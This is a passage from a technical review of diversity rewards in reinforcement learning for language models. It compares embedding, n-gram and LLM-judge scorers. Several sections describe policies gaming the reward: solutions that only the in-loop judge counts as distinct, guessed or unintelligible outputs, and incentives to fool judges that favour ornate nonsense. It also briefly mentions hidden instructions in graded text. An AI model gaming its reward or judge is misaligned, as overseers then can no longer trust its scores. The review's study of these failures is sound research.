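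If a diversity score rises while the number of approaches falls, the extra diversity must be coming from somewhere else. Lee and colleagues traced it for the BLEU version of DIVER. Let $p$ be the share of solution pairs that use the same approach, $d_{\text{same}}$ the average BLEU distance between such pairs, and $d_{\text{diff}}$ the average distance between pairs with different approaches. The overall textual diversity is

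$$T = p\,d_{\text{same}} + (1-p)\,d_{\text{diff}}$$

Between two points in training it changes by

$$\Delta T = \bar p\,\Delta d_{\text{same}} + (1-\bar p)\,\Delta d_{\text{diff}} + \Delta p\,(\bar d_{\text{same}}-\bar d_{\text{diff}})$$

where a bar marks the average of the two points. The first term is the gain from solutions that share an approach moving apart. The second is the gain from solutions with different approaches moving apart, and the third comes from a change in the mix of pairs. From step 25 to step 100, the first term made up 80.6% of the increase. The policy was mostly finding more ways to write up the same method.

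If 80% of the pairs share an approach and every pair moves apart by the same amount, the first term will automatically account for 80% of the gain. A high percentage may therefore partly reflect how few approaches the policy used at the start.

A second test by Lee and colleagues avoids this problem by holding the mix of approaches fixed. They compared sets of four solutions that all used the same approach with sets that had two solutions from each of two approaches. During training with the equation bonus, the share of distinct equations rose sharply in the single-approach sets and stayed fairly steady in the mixed ones. Solutions that used the same method came to share fewer equations, as one would expect if the policy had learned to vary its algebra.

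Both tests concern DIVER, whose bonuses count word sequences and equations. The same thing could easily happen under DQO because light rewording also increases embedding distance, but this is an inference from tests on fixed text.

### Stories that differ in subject but not in manner

An embedding reward should work better in fiction, since new content usually brings new subject matter. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* tests this directly. Its main method rewards variety in the genre, tone, style and named entities that an LLM judge finds in a group of ten stories. One comparison replaces that reward with pairwise cosine distance. Both runs started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on fiction and used the same quality reward.

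The table shows the average results for 100 prompts, with cosine distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure, ten stories per prompt | Before reinforcement learning | Cosine reward | Category reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine distance | 0.174 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Genres, out of 9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Tones, out of 3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Styles, out of 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Training on the cosine reward raised the cosine score by about a third and made the genres more varied, but the stories became more alike in tone and style. This fits the evidence that general-purpose embeddings are more sensitive to subject than to style. The category reward's lead on the last three rows is partly circular, because that policy was trained on those categories. This doesn't affect the comparison between the cosine run and its starting point.

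However, the cosine reward may not have caused the loss of variety in tone and style. The starting model completed only 11% of its stories, and the quality reward taught it to complete most of them. Learning to write conventional endings could well make stories more alike in tone and style. The category reward did counteract that pressure, but the cosine reward may have been too weak to do so.

The two runs ended with almost the same cosine distance, although only one of them trained on it. So policies can reach the same distance with quite different amounts of variety in manner, which the distance alone won't show.

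Human ratings in the same study support a similar conclusion. The researchers trained models on their story data with DQO and with DDPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and gives more weight to answers far from the alternatives in embedding space. Three people rated each set of five stories from 1 to 5.

| Method | Mean cosine distance | Human diversity rating | Human quality rating |
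|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.135 | 2.82 | 4.01 |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Category reward | 0.226 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

DDPO had the greatest distance, but people rated its stories well below the category reward's for both diversity and quality. Fewer than 2% of its stories were complete, and about 60% contained commentary that wasn't part of the story. The raters may have marked down its diversity because the writing was so poor. DQO kept the quality high, but its distance was barely above the ordinary Llama model's 0.125, so its stories weren't much more varied. Its diversity reward seems to have been too weak to have much effect, and there was little sign of gaming.

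*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines the emotional arc of stories (how the mood rises and falls) and their type of opening, two features that distance measures can easily miss. Stories still became more alike in both when models were trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the quality signal. For example, if a reward model slightly favors stories that start with a description and end in hope, the policy can give every story that shape and still earn diversity credit by changing the characters and setting.

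## Whether judges reward new ideas or unusual wording

Unlike an embedding model, an LLM judge can be instructed to ignore layout or to check whether two stories have the same kind of ending. With instructions of this kind, Lee and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 85% of solution pairs. But a judge may still give higher scores to unusual wording, regardless of its prompt. Researchers have tested this on fixed text, without training a policy on the scores, and the results differ sharply from task to task.

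### Judges that agree with people

*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha et al., 2025) builds a creativity reward from LLM graders. The graders use checklists for four qualities from the psychology of creativity: how unusual the connections between ideas are, how many connections there are, how many subject areas they cover, and how much detail the text gives them. On a sample of stories, the reward's scores correlated at 0.78 with people's creativity ratings, and at between 0.75 and 0.80 for each of the three models that wrote the stories.

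The agreement is strong for creativity in general, but novelty is only one of the four qualities. Longer stories tend to have more connections and more detail, so people and graders could agree partly because both prefer fuller stories. Singh and colleagues also used 50 annotated samples to refine the checklists to match human judgments. If the rated stories overlapped with those samples, the correlation would be inflated.

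Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, tested novelty more directly. They studied AI agents in machine-learning competitions, where an agent makes up to ten attempts at a problem in one run. Three trained annotators rated 300 attempts from 0 to 4 on how far each departed from the earlier attempts in its run. For example, adjusting a learning rate counted as routine, while switching from one model to a cross-validated ensemble counted as exploration. GPT-5 then scored the attempts with the same rubric and all the earlier attempts in its prompt.

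The table shows how closely the rankings from GPT-5 and six other measures matched the human ratings of the attempts. The two concept measures use a small language model to list the techniques in each attempt, then count how many are new.

| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| Embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| Embedding distance to the average of earlier attempts | 0.59 |
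| New concepts, allowing for similar ones | 0.54 |
| Share of entirely new concepts | 0.51 |
| Mean embedding distance to earlier attempts | 0.50 |
| Cost of adding the attempt to a similarity graph | −0.33 |

The judge performed best, and among the embedding scores, nearest-neighbor distance again beat the mean. The judge's lead depended on the model, though. Three other large models reached 0.69 to 0.70, but GPT-OSS-120B, the smallest tested, reached only 0.54, below the score for nearest-neighbor distance. Training requires many verdicts, so a developer who chooses a small judge to save money may do no better than with an embedding.

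Bhushan and colleagues also looked for three common biases and found none. GPT-5's errors had almost no correlation with the length of an attempt's plan (−0.03) or code (−0.07), and they didn't grow with the number of earlier attempts. To test for self-preference, the researchers compared GPT-5's scores with DeepSeek V3.2's. GPT-5 scored its own attempts 0.13 points higher than DeepSeek did, but the gap was 0.30 points for attempts by Qwen3-32B, so GPT-5 didn't appear to favor its own work. This test would miss any bias that DeepSeek shares.

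These results are encouraging because a diversity judge has much the same job of comparing an answer with other answers to the same prompt. But each attempt in these results consisted of a plan and working code, so elegant phrasing could make little difference.

Another of their measurements shows why a reward can't consist of novelty alone. GPT-5 rated how much the agents' solutions differed from the most similar human solutions to the same competition, again on a scale from 0 to 4. Solutions by the GPT-5 agent averaged 1.42. Bhushan and colleagues then had GPT-5 rate solutions written for a different competition, with a different type of data, and these averaged 2.39. They treat 2.39 as the score for pure irrelevance, and take the lower score as a sign that the agents stayed on task.

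The judge was right that a solution to another problem is unlike the solutions to this one. But a policy trained on that score would earn more reward by answering the wrong question than by answering the right one in a new way. An LLM judge can recognize topic drift, but the developer has to ask it about relevance as well as novelty.

### High ratings for literary nonsense

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story in The Star, describes a test of judges on prose, where wording matters much more. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate short texts out of ten for literary quality. He started with "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as bodily references, film noir and technical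 jargon.

The most extreme versions were almost meaningless, with phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated the nonsense higher over many repetitions. This happened even in reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. Heilig also added nonsense to an argument, which sometimes improved the models' evaluation of it and sometimes worsened it.

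The news story gives no average ratings, so the size of the effect is unclear. It also doesn't compare the models with human readers, and Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubted that people are very different. The models rated quality, not novelty, and a judge that compares several answers might do better. But the nonsense was unusual, so asking the models to rate novelty could well have raised its ratings further.

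Heilig had published details of a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment" and inferred that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them. The story includes no reply from the company. If he is right, the change covered particular phrases but not the general preference for nonsense, which GPT-5.4 still rated highly. A training reward can also favor particular words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing a reward signal that favored goblins.

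Heilig wrote his nonsense to find a weakness, and people can also attack a judge deliberately, such as by hiding instructions in the text it grades. A policy has no such intent, but it can gradually learn to exploit the same weakness if ornate prose keeps getting higher scores.

### Stories that experts and judges rank in opposite order

Ratings of ordinary stories show a similar preference. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas collected 431 stories of about five sentences, each built around three given words such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". About half came from 59 people and the rest from 60 language models. Two graduate students with creative-writing experience served as expert raters, 96 members of the public rated 273 of the stories, and three language models (versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4)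 rated all 431. The table shows the average creativity ratings out of five.

| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The judges preferred the stories that the experts liked least. The 60 models came from many developers, so narrow self-preference, where a model favors its own output, can't explain most of this. The non-experts shared the judges' preference, but less strongly. There were only two experts, and someone who writes for the general public might reasonably side with the other 96 raters.

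The researchers then looked for features of the stories that predicted the ratings. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that were further in embedding distance from the other stories written for the same three words. The LLM judges rated those stories lower, and rated stories with more distinct words higher. Part of this pattern may reflect the preference for stories by models, which were longer and more alike than those by people. The analysis didn't separate the effect of these features from the effect of who wrote the story.

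Even so, the result matters for a diversity reward, because the judges gave high originality scores to stories that resembled one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the model-written stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. The judges rated each story individually, and a cliché is hard to detect in a single story. A judge that is given a whole group at once, as Hu and colleagues' judge is, is much more likely to detect the repetition.

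The judges also didn't treat originality as a separate quality. Their ratings of each story's creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for the experts. If a developer multiplies a quality score by a judge's originality score and the two are nearly equal, the reward is close to the square of quality. An answer with a quality of 0.8 would then earn 0.64 and one with 0.6 would earn 0.36, so the ratio between them would grow from 1.33 to 1.78. Such a reward could narrow the policy's range of answers instead of widening it.

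The three judges agreed closely, with reliability between 0.86 and 0.94, but they may share the same preferences, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. These judges date from the GPT-4 era. Newer ones may judge writing better, but Heilig's results suggest that the preference for elaborate prose lasted at least until GPT-5.4.

### Unusual phrases that work and ones that don't

To tell a new idea from strange wording, a judge has to recognize when strange wording fails. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 26 professional writers, who made 8,618 judgments about short expressions in passages of fiction. Half the passages in the main study came from the New Yorker, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half. The writers marked whether each expression made sense by itself, worked in context, and was novel. An expression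 counted as creative if it met all three conditions.

The researchers also calculated each expression's n-gram novelty, or how rare its word sequences were in the models' training data. The 4-gram share instead compares a rollout only with others in its group, but both scores reward unusual strings. About 91% of judgments about expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty did not rate the expression as creative.

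For comparison, the writers marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel, so an expression chosen at random would usually fail the test too. Still, an increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty almost doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. But about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which describes a distant partner in plain words.

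In the human passages, rare word sequences were no more likely than common ones to fail in context. In OLMo-2's passages, however, each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty lowered the odds that an expression worked in context by 38%. In passages by the older, smaller OLMo, it lowered them by 16%. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed the same tendency in a small follow-up. For example, one GPT-5 expression that a writer marked as not working included the phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The follow-up's ten passages were too few to confirm the tendency.

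A diversity reward that encourages unusual wording will therefore probably produce a lot of wording that doesn't work, at least from models like these. Saakyan and colleagues asked five frontier models to find the novel expressions in a passage and, separately, the ones that failed in context. They scored each model with F1, on which 100 is perfect agreement with the writers. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's choices that the writers had also marked) with recall (the share of the writers' marked expressions that the model found).

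With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-5 scored 41.3 on novel expressions and 13.5 on failing ones. The other models did about as well, and all scored below 20 on failing expressions. Random selection scored 9.6 and 2.3 respectively, so GPT-5 beat chance by a larger ratio on failing expressions, and its low score there partly reflects a harder task. The writers also disagreed, so a perfect score was not possible. But a reward depends on how many flaws the judge detects, and a score of 13.5 suggests that it detects few.

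### Why missed flaws make strangeness pay

Suppose a reward adds one point for each expression the judge considers novel and subtracts one for each it considers a failure. Precision and recall can't be calculated from F1 alone, but if they are equal, both equal the F1 score, and GPT-5 would catch 13.5% of the failing expressions. Suppose GPT-5 also considers 41% of strange expressions novel, whether or not they work.

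If a policy adds 100 strange expressions that all fail in context, it gains 41 points and loses 13.5, for a net reward of 27.5. A judge that detected every failure and gave no credit for novelty to any of them would subtract 100 points.

To remove the incentive, the developer would have to make the penalty about three times the credit. But with a precision of 13.5%, about six in seven penalties would fall on expressions the writers hadn't marked as failures. The policy would lose points for many good sentences and might learn to avoid whatever the judge tends to dislike.

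The calculation depends mostly on how often the judge mistakes a failed expression for a novel one, which Saakyan and colleagues don't report. If the credit and penalty are equal, the incentive disappears when the judge makes this mistake less than 13.5% of the time. Of the expressions the writers marked as novel, they marked only 5% as failing in context. Heilig's experiment suggests that GPT models rate nonsense far more generously, although his texts were more extreme than anything a policy would normally write.

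There is also evidence that an LLM judge can detect a kind of novelty that experts value. Saakyan and colleagues used GPT-5 to count the novel and failing expressions in pairs of passages imitating a famous author, one written by a trained writer and the other by a language model. Expert readers tended to prefer the passage with more novel expressions. GPT-5's count predicted their choices slightly better than the Creativity Index, a score based on overlap with web text.

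GPT-5's count of failing expressions, however, was unrelated to the experts' choices. In a separate set of comparisons, ordinary users tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found fewer failing expressions. The judge may be detecting awkwardness that bothers casual readers but missing the kind that bothers writers.

A reward model trained on experts' edits of AI-written text may fill part of this gap. Saakyan and colleagues also tested one, and the passages it scored higher contained more expressions that worked in context and more that were creative. It gives only one score per passage, so it can't identify which phrase failed, but a training reward doesn't require that detail.

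### What the prompt asks for

Judges pay attention to style partly because of how people write their prompts. DQO gave its judge, GPT-4o-mini, two files of responses and told it to score each model from 0 to 1 for "the diversity of their generated responses". The prompt did not define diversity or tell the judge to ignore formatting.

The verdicts that Chen and colleagues print show what the judge counted as diversity. On general instructions, it gave DQO 0.8 and the ordinary model 0.4, partly because of formatting. On grade-school mathematics, it gave DQO 0.5 and plain GRPO 0.2, partly because GRPO's solutions kept opening with the same phrase while DQO's used labels such as "Step X". On short stories, it gave DQO 0.8 for its range of characters and professions, even though its explanation also listed a recurring theme of retired people reflecting on their past.

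A judge's stated reasons may not have determined its score, and in each case DQO's answers may also have differed in substance. But for a policy trained on verdicts like these, varying the headings would be much easier than finding another way to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues' prompt explicitly rules out most of these differences, and their early trials suggest that this is necessary.

Small changes to a prompt can also reverse verdicts. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked judges about solutions to practical problems that use everyday objects in unintended ways. When they asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones. When a judge evaluated the same item three times, its evaluations were consistent only 40% of the time.

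Bhushan and colleagues found much more stable results. Removing the examples from their rubric lowered GPT-5's correlation with human judgments only from 0.73 to 0.68, and removing other parts had less effect. The two findings are compatible, because a correlation across 300 attempts can stay high while many individual scores change. Lu and colleagues also used older judges and asked them for an absolute verdict on one solution, whereas Bhushan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a series of attempts to compare.

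Random variation in a judge's verdicts is probably less dangerous in a reward than a consistent preference. If the verdict on the same answer changes by chance from run to run, the changes aren't tied to any feature of the text, so the policy can't learn to exploit them. They slow training, but averaging several verdicts reduces the noise. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference for ornate prose, so the policy can still learn to write that way for a higher reward.

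A judge's usefulness also depends on whether the reward ranks outputs by their scores or requires a minimum score. Lu and colleagues had judges rate 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models. The human plots averaged 2.69 out of five and the model plots 2.02, the reverse of what Ismayilzada and colleagues found with short stories. But when Lu and colleagues required at least 4 for both logic and originality, only three of the 300 plots passed, all by people.

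The judge's score was therefore nearly useless as a pass mark, because it rejected 147 of the 150 human plots. Its ranking was still somewhat informative, and GRPO needs only the score differences within a group. The contrast with the short stories also shows that judges don't always favor machine-written text. The reversal might have occurred because film synopses leave less room for ornate prose than stories do, because the plot judge rated logic, development and originality separately, or because of the choice of judge.

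### Judging the novelty of research

Research papers are a harder test, because the novelty of an idea depends on work the judge may never have seen. Lu and colleagues took 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. They grouped the papers by the reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation, so that papers in the same group would differ mainly in the value of their ideas. Judges then read the introductions and scored each paper's contribution.

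The correlation between the judge's scores and the reviewers' was 0.159. GPT-4o had the highest correlation of any model, 0.234, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the reviewers' scores. Accepted papers averaged 2.84 for contribution and rejected papers 2.85. Lu and colleagues also used the judge's scores to predict which papers were accepted, and the predictions were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

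This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. Reviewers read the whole paper, and "contribution" covers the importance of the results as well as the novelty of the idea. Annotators agreed with the study's own labels, which covered all three of its subject areas, only 73% of the time when picking the more creative of two examples. The judges were also much weaker than current models. Still, the study does not support using a judge's opinion of an introduction to measure new ideas.

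Embeddings did no better in a smaller test. Lu and colleagues had a language model extract five core concepts from each of 30 accepted and 30 rejected papers, then measured the average embedding distance between those concepts. If new ideas join distant concepts, the accepted papers should have scored higher, but they averaged 0.420 and the rejected papers averaged 0.435.

These results are less worrying for most diversity rewards. When a reward compares rollouts within a group, the judge doesn't need to know the literature, because the prompt contains everything it has to compare. That is close to the task on which GPT-5 agreed well with annotators. The research-paper results are a bigger problem for a reward for ideas nobody has had before.

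With that kind of reward, a borrowed idea can pass as new whenever the judge doesn't know its source. Bhushan and colleagues reduce this risk by using embeddings to find the most similar solutions among 877 to 3,747 human ones for each competition before asking GPT-5 for a verdict. A language model first summarizes every solution in the same way so that differences in coding style don't hide a match. The judge can still miss a borrowed idea if the search fails to find the original, so its verdict on novelty depends partly on the embedding model it was meant to improve on.

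## What models do when rewarded by a judge

When Lee and colleagues used an LLM judge's verdicts on math solutions as a reward, the policy ended up with fewer approaches than one trained on correctness alone. Mathematics should be a favorable subject for this kind of training, because their judging prompt already agreed with people about most pairs of solutions.

### A bonus for rare approaches

Lee and colleagues kept the prompt but replaced GPT-5.2 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, because a proprietary judge would have cost too much. The Qwen judge had to sort about 12,800 groups of rollouts, from 128 problems in each of 100 training steps. Lee and colleagues report how often GPT-5.2 and Claude agreed with people but not how often the Qwen judge did, so it may have been less accurate.

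The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the method was DIVER with a new bonus. A correct rollout earned a bonus that shrank with the number of correct rollouts in its cluster, $n$. They tried three formulas:

| Bonus | Alone | Cluster of 2 | Cluster of 4 | Cluster of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1/√n | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| √(3/(n+2)) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

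The last one is a smoothed version of 1/√n, which allows for how little eight rollouts reveal about how common an approach is.

After training, they measured approach coverage (the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions) with two judges. Qwen was the in-loop judge, whose verdicts had set the reward, and GPT-5.2 was a held-out judge that had no part in the training.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Coverage, held-out GPT-5.2 | Coverage, in-loop Qwen |
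|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.19 | 60.30 | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| Plain GRPO | 27.81 | 64.44 | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 29.53 | 66.22 | 1.492 | 1.708 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 29.71 | 65.04 | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed bonus | 29.43 | 64.30 | 1.499 | 1.786 |

Accuracy held up, but all three policies covered fewer approaches than plain GRPO when scored by the held-out judge. The table gives one result per formula, with no spread across random seeds. But all three results are 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations below plain GRPO's three-seed average, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

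The runs with BLEU and equation bonuses are the fairest comparison with the judge run, because they also used DIVER and differed mainly in how they computed the bonus. Coverage was 1.52 with the BLEU bonus and 1.88 with the equation bonus. The embedding run reached 1.85, but its method differs in more than the scorer. On these figures, the judge preserved no more approaches than BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences.

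The choice of formula hardly mattered, possibly because of how GRPO normalizes rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and the judge puts seven in one cluster and one by itself. The seven each get a bonus of 0.14 under 1/n and 0.58 under the smoothed formula, while the lone rollout gets 1 under both. If these runs kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, that difference cancels, and the lone rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38 under every formula.

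The only correct answer in a group of eight also gets an advantage of 2.65. So on a problem the policy reliably solves, a rollout that the judge wrongly separates from the others is reinforced as strongly as the only correct answer in a group.

### Why the two judges change places

Before training, the GPT judge counted more approaches than the Qwen judge, and it still did after plain GRPO. After training on the Qwen judge's verdicts, the Qwen judge counted more in all three runs. In the 1/√n run, coverage fell by 38% from the untrained model under the held-out GPT judge but by only 18% under the Qwen judge. The order flipped within the first few training steps.

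Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to write solutions that only the in-loop judge rates as different. This is the most natural reading, but two of their results make it less certain.

The in-loop judge's count barely benefited from the reward. Under that judge, plain GRPO lost 16% of its coverage, and the 1/√n run lost slightly more. Only the smoothed bonus finished visibly above plain GRPO, by 0.08. If the policy was exploiting the judge, the exploit mostly offset a further loss of approaches and did little to raise the count. (The bonus itself, which depends on groups of at most eight training solutions, may have risen more than coverage did.)

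Two judges' counts can also differ this much for a policy that neither judge helped to train. For the policy trained with the BLEU bonus, Claude's count was 0.24 higher than GPT-5.2's, while in the judge-reward runs Qwen's count was 0.22 to 0.29 higher than GPT-5.2's. Perhaps any DIVER bonus leads a policy to vary its solutions in ways that other judges count but GPT-5.2 doesn't. Having Claude sort the judge-trained policies' solutions, and Qwen the BLEU policy's, would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports neither.

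The loss of approaches is therefore better established than its cause. The paper also gives no examples of what the in-loop judge classified as separate approaches. Its appendix lists the judge's settings and reports that changing the amount of smoothing made no difference.

An exploit that appears within a few steps must build on something the policy already does often, such as adding a verification step, changing notation or rearranging an equation. The judge's prompt lists such changes as irrelevant, but a smaller judge may follow that list less reliably. Checking a few dozen of the disputed pairs would confirm or refute this guess.

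A policy might also claim to use a method it doesn't use. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), which trains a model on optimization problems, has each answer declare its strategy and checks the declaration with simple rules. If the content doesn't support the declared strategy, the answer gets no diversity credit and doesn't count toward the calculation of how rare each strategy is. This kind of check is practical when each strategy leaves recognizable traces in the code, which is less often true of a written proof.

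### Credit for sets of answers

The strongest evidence in favor of judge rewards comes from Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*. Their method gives credit to sets of answers and then works out how much each rollout contributed:

1. The policy samples eight rollouts for a problem, and the judge sorts them into clusters by strategy.
2. The algorithm forms every possible set of four rollouts, 70 in all.
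3. It scores each set by multiplying the share of correct answers by the number of clusters in the set divided by four.
4. It subtracts the average score of the 70 sets from each set's score.
5. Each rollout's advantage is the average of these differences over the 35 sets that contain it.

In symbols, a set of $n$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ has the score

$$f = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)\times\frac{\text{number of clusters in the set}}{n}$$

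Because the score is a product, a set of four wrong answers scores 0, however varied it is. If seven of the eight rollouts are correct and use the same strategy, any set of four drawn from them scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. The table shows what happens to the eighth rollout in this case.

| Eighth rollout | Judge's verdict | Score of a set that contains it | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same strategy | 0.25 | 0.000 |
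| Correct | New strategy | 0.50 | +0.125 |
| Wrong | Same strategy | 0.19 | −0.031 |
| Wrong | New strategy | 0.38 | +0.063 |

In the last row, training reinforces a wrong answer and slightly discourages the seven correct ones. Orney and colleagues want this because a promising strategy may fail several times before the policy can carry it out. An ordinary diversity bonus rarely has this effect. For example, if the reward is correctness plus 0.5 times a diversity score between 0 and 1, a wrong answer can't have a positive advantage when more than half the answers are correct.

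But the table also shows that an answer can gain from a mistaken verdict. A correct answer that repeats the usual strategy should have an advantage of zero, but it gets +0.125 if the judge calls it new. By comparison, the only correct answer among eight that share a strategy gets +0.031. Scoring sets therefore doesn't remove the incentive to fool the judge, and any resistance to gaming would have to come from something else.

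### What Poly-EPO gained

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 850 steps on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The judge was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the same size as the policy. They compared Poly-EPO with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus a bonus based on the same judge's clusters. On six mathematics test sets, Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts. The base model began to overtake both GRPO versions at as few as 32 attempts.

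These gains are the best evidence in the paper, because a policy can't raise pass@k by fooling the judge. Another experiment by Lee and colleagues supports the idea that using more approaches can raise pass@k. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solve problems by following set plans, and compared groups of 16 solutions that followed one, two or four different plans. Pass@16 rose from 81.7% with one plan to 86.2% with four. But pass@k can also rise while a policy uses fewer approaches, as it did in the BLEU run.

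Poly-EPO's other measures of variety are easier to satisfy. During training, the number of strategies among correct answers rose steadily under Poly-EPO, stayed flat with the added bonus, and fell under plain GRPO. The judge that set the reward also counted these strategies. Its prompt is much looser than the one Lee and colleagues used, because it counts two solutions as different strategies if they handle any key step differently. In the prompt's example, removing absolute values by splitting into cases and removing them by squaring both sides are different strategies. A policy could therefore raise the count considerably by varying individual steps.

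Orney and colleagues also compared where solutions to the same problem diverge. They arranged the solutions in a tree that branches wherever solutions that were identical up to that point continue with different tokens. Poly-EPO's solutions branched much earlier than GRPO's, although GRPO eventually reached a similar number of branches. Early branching is consistent with the policy choosing a strategy at the start, but it can also come from differences in wording. A solution that opens with "We" branches immediately from one that opens with "Let", even if their mathematics is the same.

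As the number of samples grew, Poly-EPO's winning answers in majority voting, where the most common final answer wins, had a smaller share of the votes than the other methods' winning answers but were right at least as often. This useful property doesn't depend on the judge, but it concerns the variety of final answers, and most of these problems have only one correct answer.

The researchers also ran a test with a simpler definition of variety, which leaves less room for doubt. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model equations such as $y=x^2+3x+7$ and asked for any pair of numbers that satisfied each one. Two answers counted as different if the numbers were different. In this task and one on multiplication methods, GRPO soon settled on a single successful strategy, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. A score that depends only on the numbers is hard to game. It is also hard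 to draw a lesson about proofs from this task, because the model can find another valid pair just by choosing a new value of $x$.

During training, the policy sometimes exploited the reward by guessing the final answer without any reasoning or by writing unintelligible text. The judge is prompted to put such outputs in a separate cluster that earns no diversity credit. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that their method may still be open to gaming, as judge rewards generally are.

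The weaker baseline's results suggest that the form of the reward matters. It used the same judge and clusters but added a bonus to each rollout's correctness reward, and its pass@k deteriorated at large k, much like plain GRPO's. This fits Gao, Shi and colleagues' finding that crediting each rollout with its effect on the group preserved more variety than GRPO did with the same scorer. The comparison with Poly-EPO doesn't fully isolate the form of the reward, because Poly-EPO also dropped a correction for answer length that the GRPO baseline kept. A different weight on the added bonus might also have helped the baseline.

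### Giving rare strategies more weight

In Hu and colleagues' uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, the judge only scales each rollout's GRPO advantage. That advantage is zero when every rollout in a group is correct, so fooling the judge has no effect there. In Lee and colleagues' runs, those all-correct groups are the ones where only the judge's verdicts matter.

The incentive returns when some rollouts fail. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and all eight use the same strategy. With the weight 1/n, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.125. If the judge wrongly labels one correct rollout's strategy as new, that rollout's advantage rises to +1 and the other three get +0.14. The policy can exploit this only while it gets some answers wrong, so the incentive should weaken as it masters a problem.

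The judge was also larger than the policy. A 72-billion-parameter model judged a 7-billion-parameter policy from the same family, and 32-billion-parameter models judged policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The judge is prompted to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are "completely distinct" and to ignore differences in individual steps. This is nearly the opposite of Poly-EPO's rule, and it should reduce the reward for small variations in algebra.

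Most of the evidence is again pass@k, which Hu and colleagues summarize as the average height of its curve from one attempt up to a maximum. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with up to 256 attempts.

| Test set | Untrained | Plain GRPO | Uniqueness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
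| Medical cases | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

Plain GRPO finished below the untrained model on three of the four sets, while the uniqueness-aware policy matched or beat both on all four. With Qwen3-8B, the researchers also tried two methods that encourage exploration without a judge. The uniqueness-aware policy beat the better of them by only 0.003 to 0.012, depending on the test, and the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs. Training with the judge clearly improved on plain GRPO, but exploration methods without a judge may work almost as well.

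Of the three teams, only Hu and colleagues compared the policy's methods with methods that people use. For 20 AIME problems, they collected human solutions, merged those with the same underlying idea, and checked which methods appeared among the correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained policy covered more of the human methods than the untrained model on four problems and the same share on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the trained policy used all five human methods, while the untrained model used two.

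This count is valuable because a judge's preferences can't inflate it, but four wins and no losses would happen by chance one time in 16. The comparison is also with the untrained model rather than plain GRPO, so it doesn't show what the judge's weights added. The researchers didn't equalize the number of correct answers either. The four problems were the most complex, and on these a more accurate model may cover more methods just because it has more correct solutions to count.

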